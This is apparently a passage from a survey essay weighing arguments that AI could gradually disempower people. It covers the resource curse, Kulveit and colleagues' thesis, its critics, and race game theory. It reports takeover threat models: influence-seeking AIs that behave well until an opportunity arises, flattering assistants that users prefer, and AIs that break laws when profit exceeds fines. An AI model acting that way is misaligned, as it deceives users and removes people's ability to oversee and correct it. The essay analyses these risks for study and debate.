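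He reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Oil countries might therefore be less democratic for some lasting reason unrelated to oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) pursued this possibility by making the same kind of comparison with data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had benefited or been unaffected and that eight might have suffered.

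Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries are irrelevant. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments seized control of the industry in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found that countries with and without oil became democratic at about the same rate from 1940 to 1980. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often. They added that many oil states grew more democratic only because nearly every country did, and that the oil states lagged behind. This seems a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, but it makes the curse a much narrower claim about the past few decades.

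The oil curse appeared when governments took the oil money from companies. AI profits now go mostly to private companies, so the closest parallel to a modern oil state would be a government that owned its AI industry. If foreign AI replaced workers in countries without AI companies, those countries' governments could lose the taxes on wages and gain very little in return.

Other political scientists doubt that the curse applies generally, even now. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that it is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and that elsewhere oil may have helped new democracies survive. Mexico and Indonesia became democratic at the end of the last century while producing a lot of oil. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that there is still no consensus on whether a political resource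 curse exists, but find substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

Harris, however, is warning people who already live in democracies. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark examined 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic. They note that the theory doesn't necessarily imply any danger to existing democracies. Guyana began producing oil in 2019 and its output has grown very quickly, but Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil hasn't fundamentally transformed its politics, though a few years is a short time to judge. The evidence from oil therefore gives more reason to fear that AI revenue will keep existing autocrats in power than that it will turn democracies into autocracies.

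### Norway, Alaska and the order of events

Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, when it already had a stable democracy, a competent civil service and little corruption. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3% a year. When Drago and Laine wrote in April 2025, the fund held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Harris wants an "intelligence dividend" along these lines. But Norwegians still work and pay ordinary taxes, so their government still depends on them. Norway's example shows that a good government can manage a windfall, but not what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes.

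Alaska is a closer parallel. In 1969 it earned $900 million by selling drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay. The legislature spent the money within a few years, and many Alaskans thought it was wasted. In 1976 they voted to amend the state constitution so that at least a quarter of mineral royalties would go into a permanent fund. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

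The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money because falling oil prices had caused a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising full payments, but dividends have mostly stayed below what the old formula would give. Alaskans still had enough influence to make the dividend a central election issue, but not enough to restore it in full.

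Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* on whether institutions must come first. As they describe the study, most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic escaped the harm. Alaska set up its fund after the first windfall, but it already had elections and independent courts. Venezuela, however, had plenty of oil and was a democracy for four decades before it ceased to be one. It seems that a country can design a fund late if its elections and courts already work, though even then success isn't guaranteed.

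### Drago and Laine's remedies

Because few governments are as capable as Norway's, Drago and Laine don't want to rely on redistribution alone. They summarise their plan as "avert, diffuse, democratize".

They want governments to avert catastrophes by funding defences, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, and research on keeping AI under control. They oppose a global pause and a single national AI project because both would give a few officials enormous power. They expect frightened voters to demand measures like these after a disaster.

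Diffusing AI means building tools that people direct, and making good models cheap enough that small firms can run their own. Each person might eventually have an AI agent trained on their own knowledge and taste, and would pay tax on its earnings. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. To democratise institutions, they recommend tighter rules on campaign finance and corruption, and faster courts and legislatures. They also want governments to prepare a public fund that would hold stakes in highly automated companies and pay a fixed share of its income directly to citizens.

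The personal agents would preserve bargaining power only while their owners' judgement added something. After that, owners would earn income from them much as they would from renting out a flat. Drago and Laine admit that helping people stay productive won't work forever, but hope it will work long enough for ownership of AI to spread. Drago has a commercial interest in this part of the plan because he co-founded Workshop Labs, whose privacy-preserving approach to AI he discusses in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). The plan is also risky if powerful models spread before the defences are ready.

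A public fund has the opposite problem. If the state owned large parts of the AI industry, it would have the kind of independent income that oil states gained in the 1970s. The development economist Todd Moss has promoted one solution, called "oil to cash", for poor oil-producing countries. The government pays oil revenue to citizens and then taxes some of it back, so that it has to raise money from them. The tax would make people notice how the government spends the money, but a government that could stop the payments would still not need citizens' consent in the way it needs workers' effort.

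### Elections, property and rival elites

Drago and Laine largely accept the obvious objection to the intelligence curse, that people can vote regardless of what they produce, and they call democracy a likely precondition for breaking the curse. But they doubt that democracy would be stable on its own, since AI would make surveillance and enforcement easier for whoever was in office. The example of 1991 supports this doubt. An election result binds a government only if enough people refuse to help it ignore the result, and AI could reduce the number of people whose help the government needs.

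Autocrats have to worry about revolt instead. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both very poor in the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that this fear may disappear once AI can spot nearly every plot and drones can defeat an uprising.

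Another objection is that people will still own things. Retired people live on savings without anyone needing their labour, and a government that confiscated small investors' shares would alarm large ones. This is reassuring for people with savings, but the poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the shares that households hold. Spreading ownership more widely would help them, but it would not fully replace the security that comes from useful work. A government has a reason not to take all of a surgeon's pay, because the surgeon would soon stop working, whereas a share earns the same profit whoever owns it.

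Powerful people also compete with one another and may need the public as allies. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives roughly doubled the British electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. But rivals look for allies who have something to offer. People who can vote can offer their votes even if they have no work. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, the president's small entourage has kept the oil money to itself.

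A commenter on the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that AI able to run a whole economy would already be dangerous, so people might lose control of it before any government had time to neglect them. Drago and Laine expect progress to be gradual enough for the economic problem to come first. If they are wrong, funds and dividends won't help much, because the government paying them will have lost control of the AI too.

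## How losses of influence reinforce one another

Drago and Laine focus mainly on governments and their revenue. A few months before their essays appeared, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, with each loss making the others harder to resist, even if no AI tries to seize power. Their version for the machine learning conference ICML, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. By October 2026 the thesis had reached mainstream news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with the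 usual story of a sudden takeover.

### Explicit control and the pull of dependence

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large social systems serve people as well as they do. People control these systems explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. There is also an implicit pull towards human interests, because economies, armies and religions need people to take part. People who are starving or furious take part badly, so these systems have to meet their needs to some extent even if nobody in charge cares.

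For example, passengers who dislike a bus company's service can complain or take the train, which is explicit control. The company also needs drivers who will turn up for work, so it can't set a timetable that exhausts them. If it switches to driverless buses, passengers can still complain or take the train, but the company has one less reason to operate humanely.

Laws mostly protect explicit control, such as voting, so a country could automate its entire civil service without changing anyone's right to vote. But explicit control partly depends on implicit control, which people have because the state needs their cooperation. An election binds a president only while officials and soldiers might refuse to help the president ignore the result.

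Rulers' need for people's work has a mixed record of protecting those people. After the Black Death, labour was scarce all over Europe. Peasants in the west gained higher wages and more freedom, but over the following centuries landlords in much of the east tightened serfdom. Rulers who need people's work can also get it by force, so their dependence seems to protect people mainly when those people can refuse or leave.

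### The economy

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. If AI takes over their work and their wages fall, they also have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A growing share of trade might then be between automated companies selling each other computing, energy and machine parts.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, finds this unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that income not paid in wages goes to owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest on their behalf, and if AIs somehow earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. He expects wealth to become very concentrated but to remain owned by humans.

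Kulveit replies that ownership is only as good as the state that enforces it, and that money collected in someone's name needn't be under their control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects. The example also supports Davidson's side, though, because English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. One was beheaded in 1649 and another was driven out in 1688.

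Davidson's objection also concedes a lot, since nearly everyone would still be disempowered if a few thousand owners kept all the influence.

### Culture

Until recently, only people created, spread and consumed culture, which limited how harmful a culture could become. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful. An ideology that stopped its followers from working or fighting would also usually have lost out to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI removes this limit, because machines can keep producing and spreading an ideology however badly its human followers are doing. Davidson agrees, and considers this one of the best points in their paper.

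He doubts that culture would go wrong as a result, because people with money would still decide which culture sells. He also expects that people who consumed harmful material would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what customers want. His example is anonymous accounts that influence right-wing political discussion in the United States but are run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money. This is good evidence that influence over culture doesn't always follow wealth, but not evidence that AI will use such influence against people, since somebody will own the AI and choose what it promotes.

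*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the spiral. Distorted culture distorts politics, which leads to bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption, which distorts culture further. The paper presents social media's power to radicalise politics and shift elections as already demonstrated, but cites a work from 2014. The experiments with Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 election found no change in polarisation after three months, which suggests that culture's effect on politics is less certain than the paper claims.

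The evidence about individual users is more direct. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, hand over moral judgements, or let the AI take value-laden actions for them. They didn't count every lost skill as disempowerment, so a sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars would not qualify.

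Distorted beliefs were the most common kind, but severe cases of them occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some other cases, users asked the AI to write their romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before replying, then apparently sent the messages unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average, so a company that trains its AI on user approval may encourage them. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave feedback could explain the rise.

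Two members of the team, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how individual cases could add up. Before AI competes with people directly, people using AI will compete with people working without it. If those using AI work faster but produce work that reflects their own values less, competition will favour work that nobody fully intended. The conversations show that some people let AI speak for them, but they can't show whether this changes a whole culture.

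### The state

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and AI could reduce all these needs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and eventually to explain what existing law means. Ministers would continue to sign everything while understanding less of it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a sequence in which one loss of influence leads to another. Institutions find human deliberation slow and expensive compared with AI, so they delegate more. Officials then lose the skills they no longer use, until they can't challenge the AI's decisions. The paper gives no measurements for most of these steps, but medicine provides some evidence about lost skills. A 2025 study looked at Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths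 during colonoscopies. When doctors there worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the AI was introduced. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that military officers might think it irresponsible to keep slower human operators. Removing those operators would also remove the chance that somebody disobeys. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was false, and reported it as a malfunction. The paper suggests that countries might insist on human control of their adversaries' weapons, which would give each country a selfish reason to support a shared rule.

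### One chain in detail

The claim that losses of influence reinforce one another is easiest to assess through an example, and this one uses invented figures. Suppose haulage companies begin to replace their drivers, whose union has 100,000 members. Each member pays $600 a year in dues, and the union spends a tenth of the total, $6 million, on politics. The companies also spend $6 million a year on politics.

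The companies then replace 40,000 drivers and save $50,000 a year on each, or $2 billion. If they put 1% of the savings into lobbying, their political budget rises to $26 million, while the union's falls to $3.6 million. The two sides used to have equal budgets, but the companies now outspend the union by about seven to one. They use the money to defeat a bill that would require a human driver in every lorry, and companies that had been waiting to see whether it passed start automating too.

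The evidence for this chain varies from link to link. So far, AI seems to change many jobs without abolishing them. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees moved into supervisory roles. This might not last. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), companies that mix people and machines reduce their human share smoothly as AI improves. But once the economy has split into companies run entirely by machines and others run entirely by people, a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human ones at once. A union might therefore lose members slowly for years, see no emergency, and then lose most of the rest before it could respond.

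Money can shape law, but not reliably. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a Californian ballot measure that exempted them from treating drivers as employees. Their opponents spent about a tenth as much, and the measure passed with nearly 59% of the vote. But Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money often failed to win, and that existing policy usually survived. This suggests that lobbyists are better at blocking new laws than at repealing old ones. Where existing law doesn't restrict automation, companies only need to block new laws. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring human drivers in heavy self-driving lorries, and the governor vetoed it.

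The last link in the chain, from weaker labour law to more automation, depends on which laws the companies weaken. Removing a rule that requires a human driver would lead to more automation, but cutting the minimum wage makes workers cheaper, which gives companies less reason to replace them.

Even if every link holds, the process may stop by itself. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence on some scale, and each point lost leads to a further *g* points in the next round. The total loss is

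10 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = 10 ÷ (1 − *g*).

If *g* is 0.5, people lose 20 points in all, and if it is 0.9, they lose 100. If it is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *g* is above zero, but their conclusion holds only if it is close to 1 or higher, and nobody has estimated it. It could also be negative for a while, because the 40,000 former drivers are angry and can still vote.

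### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is much better at pursuing easily measured goals than at pursuing what people want. It is easier to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them work out whether they should, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. People would correct the measures for a while, until society became too complicated for them to see what was going wrong. He added that training might also produce AIs that seek influence, which could behave well until a war or a cyberattack gave them an opportunity. Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI do what people intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that succeeding with individual systems wouldn't be enough to prevent the decline.

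Andrew Critch moved the focus from individual AIs to the processes they take part in. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process is one whose course depends little on which agent does which part. If one company leaves a market, for example, a competitor takes over its role. In one story, automated companies trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone outside. Christiano objected that a company whose AI served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, and asked at what point such a company would start to act against its shareholders. Davidson's objection about human owners is much the same, so the dispute was still largely unsettled after four years.

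In 2023 Dan Hendrycks based a version of this argument on natural selection. Selection requires variation between individuals, retention of traits from one generation to the next, and differences in how fast variants spread, none of which is specific to biology.

AI development meets all three conditions. Companies build different models and customise them. New models inherit data, designs and sometimes outputs from old ones, and customers use some models much more than others. But variation is limited because a few companies make most of the leading models and run millions of identical copies. Developers can also change a trait deliberately between versions, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o.

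Meeting the conditions for selection doesn't show which traits will spread. Hendrycks expects selfish ones to spread. He compares an AI that never breaks the law with one that breaks it whenever the fine is smaller than the profit. If both start with half the market and use of the lawbreaker grows 10% faster each year, it has 72% of the market after ten years. If regulators' penalties instead make its use shrink by 10% a year relative to the other's, it has 26%. Selection made dogs friendlier to people because people decided which dogs to feed. So Hendrycks's conclusion depends on people losing control over which AIs succeed. That could happen if AIs come to design and choose their successors, but selection alone doesn't show that it will.

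### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He thinks their scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. He objects that both papers include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers to their own decline.

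He names several mechanisms that could change its course. People act on their beliefs about AI, and even false beliefs can have effects, as when a rumour causes a bank run. Workers who lose out may organise, and the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better at this than earlier workers were. People who feel a machine is restricting their freedom may rebel, while others grow attached to their AI companions and defend them. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

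Jedlička calls his alternative a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, possibly before such AI exists. If fear led people to stop AI, the forecast of superhuman AI might turn out false because people believed it.

This is a strong criticism of any scenario in which office software leads smoothly to human irrelevance. But his historical examples are less encouraging than they sound. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the British government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters of the 1830s did better, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who found that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months, which worked because the studios still needed them.

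Kulveit and colleagues briefly discuss revolt but assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it. So the disagreement is largely about timing. If people resist while employers and armies still need them, Jedlička is probably right that the path will change. If most people notice what is happening only once they are no longer needed, they will have lost their best means of resisting. Jedlička admits that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt might strengthen whoever was in power, and that his mechanisms don't amount to a predictive model.

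### Could AI advisers prevent it?

Many AI researchers have a simpler objection. If people had AI that reliably did what they intended, they could ask it whether they were losing power and what to do about it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks gradual disempowerment would then not threaten humanity's existence. He doesn't expect shareholders and politicians to be careless enough never to ask, or to adopt arrangements that an honest adviser says will leave them powerless. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, would solve this problem.

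Kulveit's *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that companies and states would have AI too, and could pay for better versions. Today, someone suing a large company faces other people and might outwit them. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to the company's expensive one. A company's AIs could also share information and work towards one goal, whereas millions of personal AIs would serve people who want different things. Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but he thinks people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

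David Krueger, another of the paper's co-authors, imagines two teams of people and AIs. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while the other adds that its people must stay in charge. He predicts that only the first team will survive, and that its people will no longer be in control. Greenblatt asks why both teams couldn't survive, and points out that people can let AI make every decision and still receive the profits. His reply is persuasive if human oversight weakens a team only slightly or the teams can agree on rules, but much less so if even a slightly weaker team can't survive.

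Davidson shares most of Greenblatt's doubts, but he also tries to write the most convincing version of the thesis he can. In his scenario, about twenty companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Honest assistants are available, but few people use them because their warnings sound like insults. Those who do use them are reluctant to hand over control and gradually fall behind. The users' approval ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues make it a little easier to believe that people would not want good advice. Davidson still guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

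He also suggests leaving much of the problem until later, since a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond with better AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues instead that governments should introduce taxes on AI use early, before they lose their incentive to do so. Waiting is reasonable when people will still be able to fix a problem later, but people who lose influence lose that ability.

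### Which links have evidence

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People who rely on AI lose some skills | Shown in a narrow setting | Colonoscopy study |
| Some users let AI judge or speak for them | Shown, but severe cases are rare | Sharma and colleagues |
| Companies' money can weaken labour law | Shown in particular cases | California's ballot measure, with mixed evidence from Washington |
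| Human-run companies disappear suddenly | Plausible | The model in *Organizing Intelligence* |
| AI-made culture turns people against their own interests | Plausible | The argument that harmful cultures no longer die out |
| Governments ignore voters once they need fewer officials and soldiers | Plausible | Past cases in which people refused orders |
| Weaker labour law speeds up automation | Plausible for some laws, doubtful for others | Economic reasoning |
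| The losses feed on each other strongly enough to run away | Assumed | No estimate exists |
| Resistance fails everywhere | Assumed | Disputed by Jedlička |
| People can't recover their influence | Assumed | No direct evidence |

The assumption about recovery matters most for a standard that prioritizes the ability to change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at one moment from permanent disempowerment, in which people also have no realistic way to regain influence. It allows for societies that depend heavily on AI without losing power to it. Similarly, most countries depend on electricity for nearly everything, and their governments can still regulate the companies that supply it.

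## Whether competition makes the outcome inevitable

Many governments worry that if they regulate AI, a less cautious country will overtake them, a worry most don't have about regulating electricity companies. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris calls the arms race "the only story that matters" and blames it for companies' disregard of copyright, teenage suicides and lost jobs. If he is right, good intentions won't help much, because anyone who acts on them when others don't will fall behind.

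A simple game shows the problem. Two competitors, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to hold back or race. The payoffs are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, since A would race even if it were certain that B was holding back.

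Now suppose that the winner can't control what it builds, so racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back too, which makes mutual restraint stable. But mutual racing is also stable, because a competitor that holds back while the other races still gets 0 when it could have had 1. This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating. Here trust does matter. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth

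2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*,

so A should hold back if *p* is above one half. Inspections that raised *p* could end this race, but on their own they would do nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

Harris told Democracy Now! that the race changes once the fear of everyone losing outgrows the fear of losing to a rival. This is roughly the move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If the danger were so great that any race ended in disaster for everybody, every outcome except mutual restraint would be worth 0, so a side would be no worse off for holding back even if its rival raced.

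Both sides have to believe this, though. Suppose Beijing thinks racing alone is worth 2 while Washington still thinks it is worth 4. Washington then races whatever Beijing does, so Beijing races too, because it gets 1 if it races and 0 if it doesn't.

To show that leaders' beliefs can change, Harris cites *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Harris adds that after Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, the White House sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a note crediting the film, but Meyer has called that story a myth. The two leaders did sign a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. They shared a fear of nuclear war and could check compliance through inspections in each other's countries, which gave them the two things a stag hunt needs.

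A prisoner's dilemma is also easier to escape if the competitors meet repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. If the chance of another round is always *d*, continued restraint is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), while racing now is worth 4 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good if *d* is one third or more. However, if the first country to build superintelligence gains a lead that nobody can reverse, its rival cannot punish it in a later round. So the race argument depends on how large and how permanent a victory would be.

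### A race with more than two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

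Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1 ÷ *n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. So teams are more reckless when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when cutting corners makes up for more of a gap in skill.

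The other cases have longer formulas. With *μ* = 2, so that a team abandoning all safety can make up half of the largest possible gap in skill, they give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
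| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in this model becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable their rivals are, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. AI companies are probably nearest to the last column, because they publish their models' scores on many of the same tests. The model doesn't cover knowing whether a rival has kept a promise, which makes restraint easier in a stag hunt. Armstrong and colleagues point out that keeping capabilities secret can also make it harder for teams to trust one another.

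These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has exactly one winner and no government, and no team can drop out. But in the model, the same kind of competition can lead to almost no risk or to very high risk, so we can't tell how a race will end just from knowing that there is one.

It also suggests why controls on chip exports to a rival might not raise the leading team's safety level. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, that level is 0.5. If export controls widen the lead to 0.5 but raise the enmity to 1, the safety level stays at 0.5.

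### The case for determinism

A determinist could accept all of this and reply that it concerns only how carefully people reach an outcome that is already fixed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take this view in *The future of AI is already written*. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

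Their main evidence is that inventions tend to be made soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

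Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint fails when a technology offers quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages. They say the obvious counterexamples don't fit that description. The United States could nearly give up building nuclear power stations because coal and gas do the same job. Human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation, and would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. Nuclear weapons, however, spread despite efforts to stop them. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad when exporting the machines was illegal, and American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

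They think AI that does whole jobs is this kind of technology. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect that people may delay or regulate such AI but can't forgo it.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-wrote the essays on the intelligence curse, answers Mechanize's argument point by point. He observes that people don't always adopt a technology when they have the prerequisites, since people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts. His best objection is that nobody could prove the theory wrong. Mechanize can say that a technology people gave up didn't offer a decisive advantage, and that one they adopted late was always inevitable. To make the claim testable, Mechanize would need to say in advance how large an advantage counts as decisive and how long people would have to resist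 a technology to disprove the theory.

Drago also asks why a company would need to recruit engineers for something inevitable. This argument is less persuasive, because someone might be sure that full automation will come by 2100 and still want it by 2040. But anyone who gives that answer accepts that people's choices can move the date by decades. Those decades matter a great deal to the people who would be working in them, and to a country that needs time to spread ownership of AI or write laws about it.

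Even if full automation is certain, disempowerment might not be. *Human agency at stake*, a LessWrong essay, accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that automation isn't what curtails human agency. It is right to separate the two. Norway and Equatorial Guinea, for example, pump oil with much the same equipment, but Norwegians gained far more from the oil. Barnett and colleagues offer evidence about which machines people will build, but very little about who will control them.

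### Technologies that people held back

Harris's examples of successful restraint are more useful if we consider how much people gave up and how easily others could have copied the technology.

| Technology | What happened | Gain from using it | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | Production nearly ended after a 1987 treaty | Modest, since substitutes were available | Easy |
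| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | The last was in 1980 | Small once countries could test underground | Hard |
| Editing embryos to make babies | Very rare, and illegal in many countries | Small so far | Fairly easy |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | Very large | Hard |
| Combining DNA from different species | Scientists paused some experiments in 1974, then resumed under rules | Very large, but few people knew it yet | Easy |
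| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Farmers have grown almost none for over two decades | Moderate | Easy |

Nuclear weapons are a better example of restraint than Barnett and colleagues allow. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Dozens of governments that could probably have built a bomb have decided against it, though many did so under American protection.

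But inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which is hard to make. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading systems within months. They are mostly right about copying existing systems, but training a leading model from scratch still takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company makes most of them. Governments could therefore restrict chips, somewhat as they restrict uranium, to slow down whoever wants to build the next system. They would have much less control over people who download a finished one.

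The pause in genetic engineering is the closest parallel to an AI pause. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the dangers. Scientists largely complied, met at Asilomar in California the following year to discuss safeguards, and went back to work under official guidelines from 1976. The technique later became the basis of a large industry, so people can pause a technology that turns out to be very profitable. But most of the researchers depended on public grants and companies had invested very little, whereas AI companies have investors who expect a return.

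Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops is evidence that a rich region can refuse a useful technology for decades while its competitors adopt it. Europe could bear the losses, partly because its farmers still feed their animals imported modified soya. A country that refused AI might fall behind much faster if AI raises growth as much as Mechanize expects.

In none of these cases did the world lastingly restrain a technology that offered a huge, immediate gain and was easy to copy. The cases therefore disprove the claim that people never control technology, but not the narrower claim that they never control technologies with overwhelming advantages. AI may be harder to restrain than anything in the table.

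Besides refusing a technology, people can steer development by supporting an alternative. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised when it cost more than coal, until it could compete without help. It now supplies roughly a third of the world's electricity. He wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that keeps people useful. He warns that this would have to happen early, because people can pay for such tools only while they still earn wages.

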